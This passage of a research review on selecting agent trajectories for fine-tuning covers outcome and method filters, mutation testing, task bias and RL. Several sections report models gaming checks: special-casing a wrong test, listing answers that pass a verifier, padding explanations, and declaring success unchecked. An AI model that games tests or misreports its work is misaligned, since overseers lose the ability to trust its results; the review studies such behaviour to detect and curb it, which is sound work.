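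To exclude questions a model could answer from memory, Xia and colleagues removed the 2% that one model got right without searching. They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for search or reasoning shortcuts in trajectories that reached the correct answer. In the second round of training, this filtering cut 16,494 trajectories to 3,450. The remaining trajectories also had more searches and more detailed reasoning, so shortcuts may account for only part of the reduction.

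In the first round, however, they kept the shortcuts, arguing that a small student benefits from varied strategies early in training. Both choices are plausible, since a shortcut can work well for one question but be a poor lesson for harder ones. No experiment isolates the effect of the check.

### Learning to cheat from clean data

Even a perfect check on results may not be enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), three researchers posting as ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout fine-tuned a model on solutions that contained no cheating, and it cheated more often afterwards. The experiment had three steps:

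1. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems and tests, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to cheat by writing a special case for the wrong one. An extra instruction encouraged it to do so, and it cheated 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept only those that didn't cheat. A language model judged the solutions, and the researchers then looked through the results by hand and removed two or three cheats that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
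3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the instruction that encouraged cheating.

On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than it had before training. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, cheating fell. Without the instruction, the increase was nearly as large as the effect of ordinary training on only cheating solutions. One reader pointed out that this comparison is uneven because the ordinary training kept the instruction.

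The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each solution. The model mentioned the tests in about half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered working around the wrong test but wrote the correct function. The student trains on this reasoning as well as the code, so it learns to think about getting around tests even when nothing in the prompt suggests it.

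Some of the effect carried over to other models trained on the same 146 examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot before training. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that every model still cheated more than when it was trained with the instruction left in.

This is a small experiment on one kind of coding problem, and the researchers say the mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today. They also didn't train a model on the code alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible. Another reader suggested masking the reasoning, which would be a similar test.

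Still, even a perfectly accurate filter would have accepted all 146 examples if it checked only results. This matters for agents because developers often give a teacher help that the student won't have, as *From Patches to Trajectories* does with the developers' own fix. Traces of that help can remain in the reasoning after the developer removes it from the prompt.

### Hidden tests and deliberately broken solutions

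When the check has a gap, the obvious remedy is to improve the check. Hiding the tests from the agent prevents it from writing code for particular test cases, but hidden tests can have gaps too. A developer can look for gaps with mutation testing, which involves making small changes that break a correct solution and counting how many of the broken versions the check rejects.

Checks for agent tasks vary widely in the share of near misses they catch. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, the checks for 89 tasks caught every near miss. For each of another 33 tasks, the checks accepted at least one, and the average catch rate across those tasks was 53%. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes how a check can accept outputs that agree with each other but are wrong. For example, an agent might put the same incorrect total in a spreadsheet and an email, and a check that only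 compares the two would pass them. The paper's method sets the expected values to those of a correct run. It also tests the checks by introducing errors into correct runs, and drops any task whose checks catch fewer than half of the errors.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses mutation testing to train a coding agent to write better tests. The agent writes both a fix and a test for it. Software then makes altered versions of the fix, and the benchmark's own tests confirm which are wrong. The agent earns a higher reward if its test rejects more of the wrong versions. This training uses RL after a round of SFT, so the results don't show how well mutation testing would work as a filter for SFT data.

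Before any of this training, the agent's typical test contained no assertions, the statements that make a test fail when a result is wrong, so it could hardly reject anything. Afterwards the typical test had 11. How well the tests worked depended on where the wrong fixes came from:

| Source of the wrong fixes | Rejected by the agent's tests |
|---|---|
| Kinds of alteration used in training | 91% |
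| Kinds of alteration held out from training | 84% |
| A separate generator, also held out | 79% |
| Genuine failed repairs by other systems | 74% |

The tests also rejected 22% of correct alternative fixes. If a fifth of a developer's candidate fixes were wrong, and tests rejected 74% of the wrong fixes and 22% of the correct ones, about 8% of the fixes that passed would be wrong.

A perfect score against a few mutations is also weak evidence. If a test rejects all of $M$ independently chosen mutations, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar mutations that would get past it is

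$$1 - 0.05^{1/M}$$

The limit is 26% for 10 mutations and falls to 5% with 59. It applies only to mutations of the same kind, and the table shows that real mistakes were harder to catch.

Strict checks can reject good work for superficial reasons. In an audit of 1,200 cases for Li and colleagues' scientific-software tasks, the check rejected six valid outputs. All six described the correct shape but divided its surface into pieces differently.

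### Altering the task

A developer can instead keep the check and change the task so that a shortcut fails but a sound method still works. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues do this with logic puzzles about trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). In a simple example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model must find a rule that explains the directions. A sound answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A shortcut is to list each train's direction, as in "train0 goes east, train1 goes west".

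An ordinary check accepts both the rule about red cars and the list of trains, because both give the right direction for every train. Helff and colleagues rename the trains t1 and t2, keep their colors the same, and check the same answer again. The rule still works, but the list fails because it uses the old names. The test needs no new attempts by the model and no access to its reasoning. It also catches lists disguised as rules, such as GPT-5's rule that a train goes east if it has any of a series of individually named cars.

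Models took more shortcuts when the puzzles were harder and when they reasoned more. GPT-5-mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest. Models that hadn't been trained with RL on automatically checked tasks took none. To test the cause, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model with RL. The copy trained with the ordinary check developed a gap between its scores on the original and renamed puzzles, while the gap stayed near zero for the copy rewarded for answers that passed the renamed version. The evidence comes from one set of puzzles, and they didn't test the method on SFT data. But a teacher that learned such shortcuts through RL could pass them to a student through trajectories that an ordinary check accepts.

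The alteration has to affect whatever the shortcut relies on. Renaming the regions in the shop-order file would not expose a run that averages the whole year. Adding 5 to every West order in March raises West's March average from 50.30 to 55.30, above South's 52.75, so the correct answer becomes "West". If West's orders are spread evenly over the year, its yearly average rises by only about 0.4, so South probably still leads overall. Rerunning each agent's saved commands on the new file would then distinguish the two methods. However, the developer would think of this alteration only if they already suspected that runs might ignore the month.

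### Reviewing the reasoning

Reading the reasoning can expose a flaw that the developer didn't anticipate. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking guide for each mathematics problem, with requirements aimed at the six kinds of flaw. A smaller model then used the guide to score each solution from 0 to 10. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model with RL on these scores and another on correct answers alone.

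Mang and colleagues measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. The rate was 26.7% for the model trained on answers and 62.6% for the one trained on reasoning scores. Across the evaluation, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer solutions giving the model more chances to make small mistakes.

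Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether the reasoning was sound, but its judgments agreed well with those of human experts and didn't favor the new method. It is less clear whether the marking guides caused the improvement or whether any feedback from such a strong model would have helped as much. The experiment used RL on problems solved without tools, so it doesn't show that the same scores would select better agent trajectories for SFT.

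A developer who used them that way would still let some flawed runs through. In a test of the scoring model, 98.2% of the solutions that scored 0 had flawed reasoning, but so did 17.6% of those that scored 10.

Models can also learn to satisfy an incomplete review. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. One check tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. When trained with RL to pass this check, the model began to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. A single round of filtering a teacher's trajectories carries less of this risk, because the teacher doesn't learn from the scores. But if the student then produces the data for further rounds of filtering and fine-tuning, each round will favor whatever reasoning the reviewer accepts, including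 padding.

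## Does stricter selection produce better agents, and what does it throw away?

Stricter selection usually helps when the pool contains many failed or badly conducted runs. When most runs are already good, it helps much less and can remove hard tasks and examples of agents recovering from mistakes. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because few experiments change only the selection, and experiments rarely measure whether the fine-tuned agent succeeds more consistently.

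### What would a fair test look like?

In a fair test, both student models start from the same base model and differ only in which runs they train on. They should train on the same number of examples, or preferably the same number of tokens, since long trajectories contain more text than short ones. Otherwise the effect of the filter can't be separated from the effect of data volume. DataMind had this problem because its best version also had the largest number of agreeing runs.

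Training also involves chance, so researchers should train several students on each dataset, using different random seeds. In Slinko and colleagues' masking experiments, two models that differed only in their seed scored 1.1 points apart on average. If that is typical, two students trained on equally good data will differ by more than about 2.7 points one time in twenty. Many claimed gains from filtering are no larger than 2.7 points.

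The test should measure repeatability as well as average success. Two models with nearly the same pass rate can differ greatly in how many tasks they solve every time, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 did. A filter meant to select repeatable paths could improve only pass^k or only the average pass rate.

A filter also changes which tasks are in the data. To find out whether agents learn more from sound runs than from lucky ones, a developer would have to compare the two kinds of run on the same tasks, and none of the experiments below clearly does this.

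### Selected runs against random ones

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, compared selected and random runs in equal numbers. They wanted to train coding agents without setting up a working test environment for every project, which is expensive and often impossible. The agents therefore worked in a plain Linux system that had the project's code but not the software needed to run it, and this produced 16,000 trajectories with no test results. A separate model, the verifier, then scored each final patch:

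1. It reads the issue and the developers' own fix, and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it might break.
2. For each question, a sub-agent searches the code with read-only commands and returns a short answer with evidence.
3. The verifier reads the answers and the candidate patch and gives a verdict of 1 or 0. The probability of 1 relative to 0 is the patch's score.

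On a test set drawn from SWE-bench Verified, the new verifier scored a correct patch above a wrong one about 81% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best earlier trained verifier. Because it searches the code, it can accept a good patch that looks different from the developers' fix, which SERA's comparison of changed lines could not do. One patch that passed the tests scored 0.468 on text similarity and 0.996 with the new verifier.

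Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B separately on the 4,000 highest-scoring trajectories, on 4,000 random ones, and on the whole pool. They also trained a student on 4,000 trajectories collected in full test environments. The table gives the percentage of issues each student resolved on three benchmarks.

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
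| None | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| All 16,000 | 58.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 |
| Random 4,000 | 58.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| Selected 4,000 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| 4,000 from full test environments | 60.0 | 48.3 | 33.9 |

The three benchmarks have about 1,530 tasks in total, so these percentages imply that the student trained on selected runs solved about 46 more tasks than the student trained on random runs. With this base model, the student trained on random runs solved about as many tasks as the untrained model, and training on four times as much unselected data did no better.

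This is good evidence for a fairly basic kind of filtering. The verifier predicts whether the final patch is correct, so it acts as an outcome filter without running tests, and it would score a patch that was right by luck as highly as one that followed from careful work. The pool was unfiltered, so the random sample presumably contained many failures. The experiment therefore compares probable successes with a mixture of successes and failures, and doesn't test whether choosing more strictly among the successes would help.

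The verifier's own training has the same weakness: as in other rejection sampling, some of the kept reasoning could be unsound. Zeng and colleagues kept a teacher's examples of verification only if the verdict matched the test result. They suggest that the verifier therefore learns to reason its way to a verdict instead of learning from lucky matches, but with only two possible verdicts, a guess will often match.

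### Requiring a good result and a good method

A filter that checks the method as well as the result comes closer to excluding lucky successes. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, built one for agents that train other models. Each agent gets a base model, a GPU and a few hours to raise the model's score on a target benchmark by finding data, choosing settings and running the training.

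Such an agent can easily succeed by luck. It might try one set of training settings after another, without looking at what the model gets wrong, until one happens to raise the score. The outcome filter keeps this run because the final model improved, but the behaviour filter removes it. The behaviour filter also removes runs that trained repeatedly on tiny datasets with a badly configured end-of-text marker, failed to submit a usable model, or cheated.

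Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three versions of the data and tested it on 12 combinations of base model and benchmark. A score of 0 means the agent did not improve the base model, and 100 means it matched or beat the official instruction-tuned version.

| Filter | Average score | Combinations improved |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 30.7 | 7 of 12 |
| Outcome only | 26.1 | 8 of 12 |
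| Both | 53.3 | 9 of 12 |

Without this training, the model scored 5.8. Adding the behaviour filter doubled the score from the outcome filter alone, so successes achieved by bad methods seem to have been poor examples. Adding the outcome filter to the behaviour filter helped nearly as much, so sound-looking attempts that failed also seem to have been poor examples. This is the most direct support here for checking both outcomes and behaviour.

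The size of the effect is much less certain. With only 12 combinations, one that goes from 0 to 100 raises the average by 8.3 points. More than half of the gain over outcome-only filtering came from one benchmark of software calls, where the score rose from 32.6 to 95.1. The paper doesn't give the number of trajectories in the two alternative datasets or results from repeated training runs. Using both filters should leave the least data, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the gain, but the filters may also have changed the mix of tasks.

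### Choosing among runs that are all correct

If every run in the pool is correct, an outcome filter has nothing to remove. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied this situation on mathematics problems without tools. They collected correct solutions to the same 500,000 or so problems from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and trained four students on each teacher's solutions. Every student did better with the solutions from gpt-oss-120b. The average advantage over five benchmarks was about 5 points for three students and 21 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

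The two teachers differed in how often they proposed new ideas: a model's labels put the share of such steps at 33.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 22.5% for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-R1 also more often made a second proposal without working out the first. Student models learned these patterns from their teachers.

To test whether this branching was harmful, Li and colleagues ranked DeepSeek-R1's solutions by the share of steps that contained words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively". They then trained students on either the half with the lowest share or the half with the highest, for the same number of training steps. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The length limit is the maximum number of tokens the student could write during testing.

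| Student and length limit | All solutions | Least branching half | Most branching half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 | 57.4 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 50.5 |

The test is well designed because it includes the opposite selection. If training on less data were enough to improve the student, both halves would have helped, but only one did. Removing only the most branching 10% gave Qwen2.5-7B larger gains of 1.8 and 3.6 points at the two limits, so a mild filter may be enough. The scores average many attempts at most of the benchmarks' problems, which reduces noise in testing but not chance differences between trained students.

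The result may not hold for agents, because an agent's detour may be useful exploration, whereas a new idea that leads nowhere in a mathematics solution produces no new information.

### Does a quality score help coding agents?

Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, ran 16 experiments on choosing trajectories for a coding agent. LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small set of added weights. Of the 67,074 trajectories in the pool, 32,161 had resolved their issue. Han scored each successful trajectory's quality on four components: how rarely the agent repeated an action that had just failed, how few steps it took, how varied its actions were, and how often it used what it had observed.

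Keeping only successful runs made no detectable difference. With 500 or 1,000 examples, the student did about as well when trained on a random sample from the whole pool, in which roughly half the runs had failed. Choosing the runs with the highest quality scores changed the result by less than 1% at these sizes, whereas doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 examples improved it by about 13%.

At 2,000 examples, selection appeared to start working, with a statistically significant improvement of 3.6%. However, the student was a 7-billion-parameter model that would have solved almost none of the usual benchmark tasks, so Han measured its loss on held-out trajectories instead of its success. Lower loss means that the student better predicts what the teacher did. The 3.6% improvement was on test trajectories that Han had chosen with the same quality score:

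| 2,000 training examples | Loss on high-scoring test runs | Loss on random test runs | Loss on low-scoring test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.419 |
| Highest quality scores | 0.373 | 0.394 | 0.427 |

The two students predicted randomly chosen test runs equally well. Selection made one of them better at predicting the kind of run it had trained on and worse at predicting the other kind, which we would expect whether or not the score measures quality.

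Held-out loss is a doubtful measure of success. Li and colleagues found that student models reached a much lower training loss on DeepSeek-R1's solutions but then solved fewer problems. That comparison involved two different datasets, so it isn't a direct refutation, but it shows that text can be easy to predict without being useful to learn from. Also, none of Han's fine-tuned models produced a correctly formatted tool call in testing. Han's study is therefore weak evidence about whether selection helps or harms working agents.

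### Why would a wrong answer be worth learning from?

Two studies of mathematical reasoning found that removing wrong answers harmed the student model in some way. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether RL transfers to new subjects better than SFT only because it normally uses more data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 benchmarks in other subjects, such as science, planning and common sense.

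Training SFT on as many correct solutions as RL had used (39,623) brought the student's average on the other subjects close to that of the RL model. Adding 98,641 solutions with wrong answers, so that SFT used as many solutions in total as RL, raised the average further to 43.7, compared with 43.8 for RL and 33.8 for the untrained model.

More data also means more training, so Hou and colleagues trained another student for three passes on the correct solutions alone, which took about as much computing as one pass through the full set. This student did worse on the other subjects than the one trained on the full set. Adding new solutions evidently helped more than repeating correct ones, even though the new ones ended in wrong answers.

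The proposed reason is that a solution with a wrong answer can consist mostly of valid steps. Hou and colleagues gave random samples of the wrong solutions to two judge models. The first rated the intermediate reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and the second in 82%. The researchers then checked 200 of each judge's labels by hand and disagreed with 3 of the first judge's and 15 of the second's.

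A calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, and a single error spoils the answer. Then $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, of solutions fail. But a failed solution contains only about 1.6 wrong steps on average, so 97% of its steps are right. SFT gives every token the same weight, so the student mostly trains on valid reasoning. In practice errors aren't independent, because an early mistake can make every later step useless even if each follows correctly from the one before.

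Hou and colleagues also replaced about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones, and the average hardly changed (43.4 instead of 43.7). They take this to suggest that the wrong solutions were no more harmful than extra correct ones. But they replaced only about a tenth of the wrong solutions, so any harm from the rest would not have shown up.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (*Learning from Mistakes*, 2026) went further and trained some student models only on wrong answers. They sampled solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, split them into right and wrong, and trained separate students on equal numbers of each. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 53.5% on mathematics with either set. On three benchmarks of general reasoning, it scored 66.2% after training on the wrong answers and 51.4% after training on the right ones. All five students they tested did better outside mathematics when trained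 on the wrong answers.

This result is less surprising given that wrong answers come mostly from hard problems. Unless both sets covered the same problems, the comparison mixes correctness with difficulty, and a student could learn more from a serious attempt at a hard problem than from another easy problem.

Many of the answers marked wrong may also have been correct. When a model sorted the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions by type of error, it put 71% in a category called "Evaluation System" and only 5% in logical errors. The category's name suggests a problem with the marking more than with the reasoning.

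Benchmark scores outside mathematics partly depend on whether the student still answers in the expected format. MMLU-Pro, a benchmark in both studies, has ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%. Yet one of Hou and colleagues' SFT students scored 1.1%, so it must usually have failed to give a readable answer. Some of the apparent transfer of reasoning could therefore come from differences in how well students kept their old answering habits.

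Tian and colleagues' own explanation is that wrong solutions are more varied and keep the student from settling on a narrow set of templates. Students trained on them used more words such as "maybe" and "wait". This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that hesitant, branching solutions make worse training data. But Li and colleagues tested on mathematics, where training on wrong solutions gave Tian and colleagues' students no consistent advantage. A narrow, direct style may work best on tasks like those in training, and a more exploratory style on unfamiliar ones. If so, the right filter depends on which kind of task the agent will face.

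As an alternative to discarding anything, Tian and colleagues trained on all the solutions but changed their weights after each pass through the data. If the loss on an example has fallen by $\Delta$ since the previous pass, its new weight is

$$w = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Examples that the student is learning slowly get more weight, and early in training these were more often wrong solutions. Compared with ordinary training on the same mixture, this raised Qwen2.5-7B from 52.7% to 55.2% on mathematics and from 65.6% to 67.3% on general reasoning. For agents the method could be risky, since a lucky guess is also hard to learn from the text before it and might get extra weight for that reason.

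### Comparing the results

| Study | Stricter data | Compared with | Result | Same number of examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Patches judged likely to be correct | Random runs | Better by 2.4 to 3.4 points | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | Good result and good method | Good result only | 53.3 against 26.1 | Not stated |
| Li and colleagues | Least branching half | Most branching half | Better by 2.4 to 5.3 points | Yes |
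| Han | Highest quality scores | Random runs | No difference on random test runs | Yes |
| Hou and colleagues | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers | Worse outside mathematics | No, but similar computing in one test |
| Tian and colleagues | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only | Level in mathematics, worse outside it (Qwen2.5-7B) | Yes |

None of these six studies reports pass^k or results from several training seeds in its main results. Hou and colleagues say they lacked the resources to repeat the training. The comparisons that favour selection are therefore promising, but each comparison, for or against, is fragile on its own.

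The results that favour training on wrong answers all come from reasoning without tools, and results for agents are less encouraging. In an experiment by Slinko and colleagues, adding failed coding runs without masking lowered the score. DataMind's student model also got worse without the agreement filter. SERA found no clear effect from stricter agreement, but its less strict pool may have been mostly sound already.

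Training on failed runs may harm agents more than models that only write solutions. A mistake in a written solution affects only the text that follows, but an agent's mistake can also change a file or a booking, so even sensible later steps start from the wrong state. A failed coding run may also end with the agent declaring success without checking. These are plausible reasons to filter agent data more strictly, but no experiment has directly compared the effect on agents with the effect on models that write solutions.

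### The bias towards easy tasks

Strict filters remove hard tasks faster than they remove lucky successes. If a developer keeps a task only when all $k$ attempts succeed, a task with pass rate $p$ survives with probability $p^k$. With $k = 1$, a task with a 90% pass rate is three times as likely to survive as one with a 30% pass rate. With $k = 3$, it is 27 times as likely.

The earlier mix of two-path tasks shows what a developer gets in return. The agent takes the sound path in 80% of attempts on the easier tasks, but in only 20% on the harder ones.

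| What the filter requires | Share of guesses | Share from harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 18% | 31% |
| Three successes at the same task | 9% | 8% |
| Three successes on the same path | 1% | 21% |

Repeating the task halves the share of guesses but removes most of the harder tasks. Repeating the path removes nearly all the guesses and keeps far more of the harder tasks, because it doesn't count the agent's worse attempts against a sound run. The bias against harder tasks therefore comes largely from measuring success by task, which is easier than measuring it by path.

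Gao and colleagues' agents show this effect. The task collection included many difficult mathematical reasoning problems, but the teachers rarely achieved a measurable improvement on them, so the outcome filter removed most of those runs. The student trained with both filters then scored 0 on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, but 95.1 on software calls.

A filter can introduce a similar bias even if it doesn't check for success. When Li and colleagues removed the longest 20% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions instead of the most branching 20%, average accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.5 points. The longest solutions probably belonged to the hardest problems, so a filter that favors short runs may be removing hard problems when it appears to remove waste. The verifier in *Dockerless* could introduce the same bias, because it ranks all patches together and may give the highest scores mainly to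 simple fixes.

Easy tasks are also the ones from which a model has least to learn. Suppose that a model trains on its own successful runs of a task. Filtering makes each successful run $1/p$ times as likely as before, so the distance between the model's current behaviour and the behaviour it is asked to copy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \text{success}) \,\|\, \pi\big) = -\log p$$

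Here $\pi$ is the model's distribution over runs. The distance is 1.2 for a task with a pass rate of 30%, 0.1 at 90%, and zero at 100%. A student copying a different teacher can still learn from the teacher's easy tasks, but only if the student is worse at them than the teacher.

*SWE-Master* (2026), a training recipe for coding agents, drops tasks on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, and its score rose from 54.2% to 57.8%. Tasks that always fail contribute nothing to a set of successful runs, so the gain presumably came from removing the tasks that always pass, which are the only tasks a rule requiring perfect repeatability would have kept.

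Agents can learn the most from tasks with mixed results, but these tasks also have the highest share of lucky successes. A developer can keep these tasks and check each successful run for luck, either by repeating its path or by examining its method.

Hard tasks that the teacher never completes need a different approach. *Exploring Expert Failures* (2025) finds useful actions in a teacher's failed runs and adds them to the training data, leaving out harmful ones. Its agent succeeded on 62% of the tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 53.6% for ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning. The method is similar to masking the harmful steps in failed runs, and its success suggests that discarding failed runs entirely loses some of the only available evidence about how to approach the hardest tasks.

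### Losing the examples of recovery

A filter that favours clean runs also removes examples of recovery, which were already scarce among the candidate runs in *Trajectory2Gym*.

Han's experiments suggest that selecting runs by quality score may discard useful examples of recovering from errors. The most influential component of the score penalized agents for repeating a failed action, so the selected runs probably contained fewer errors and fewer recoveries. The student trained on them was worse at predicting the teacher's behaviour in low-scoring, messier runs than one trained on randomly selected runs. The gap grew from 0.5% with 500 examples to 1.2% with 1,000 and 1.9% with 2,000.

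Being worse at imitating messy runs is not always a loss. In some of those runs, the agent tries the same broken command over and over, and a good student shouldn't predict that. The measure can't distinguish this useless repetition from a sensible second attempt. To tell them apart, a developer could start students from a saved state just after an error and count how often each one recovers.

Han's scoring rule counts a retry whenever the agent uses the same tool in a similar way after an error. It can therefore penalize an agent that reads the error message and corrects its command, as well as one that ignores the error and runs the same command again. Counting only unchanged retries would keep more of the recoveries.

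### Is reinforcement learning better for reliability?

We might expect RL to produce more reliable agents because it keeps sampling from the current model and penalizes failures. The studies in this section give only a limited comparison, and they measure average success rather than reliability.

In *Dockerless*, adding RL to the student trained on selected runs raised its score from 60.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 47.7% to 50.0% on the multilingual benchmark, but left it almost unchanged on SWE-bench Pro (35.3% and 35.2%). RL with rewards from real test results did slightly better, at 62.4%, 51.3% and 35.7%. RL with rewards from a weaker verifier improved none of the three scores. RL evidently depends on a good verifier at least as much as filtering does.

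Hou and colleagues found that SFT could match RL outside mathematics, and slightly exceed it (44.4 against 43.8) when a tenth of the data came from a second teacher. But the best SFT data came mainly from a version of the same model already trained with RL. With the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B alone, the student averaged only 36.7. These results show that SFT can pass on much of what RL achieved, but they don't show that a developer could have skipped RL.

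Ordinary RL also may not make an agent highly repeatable. When every attempt in a GRPO group succeeds, the advantages are all zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time will pass all eight attempts in a group 43% of the time. The training signal therefore weakens as the agent becomes more reliable. *SWE-Master* has a similar effect because it drops tasks that always pass.

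Those last failures matter most for pass^k, however. Raising a task's pass rate from 50% to 60% increases its pass^8 from 0.4% to 1.7%, while raising it from 90% to 100% increases pass^8 from 43% to 100%. Strict selection concentrates the training data on tasks that the teacher solves reliably, so it could make a student succeed more consistently on those tasks even if its average score hardly changed. The bias towards easy tasks would then be partly a benefit, at least for an agent that does routine work.

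Researchers could check this with little extra effort, because Li and colleagues already sampled 32 attempts at each problem in two of their benchmarks. That is enough to calculate pass^8 for every filter they tried.
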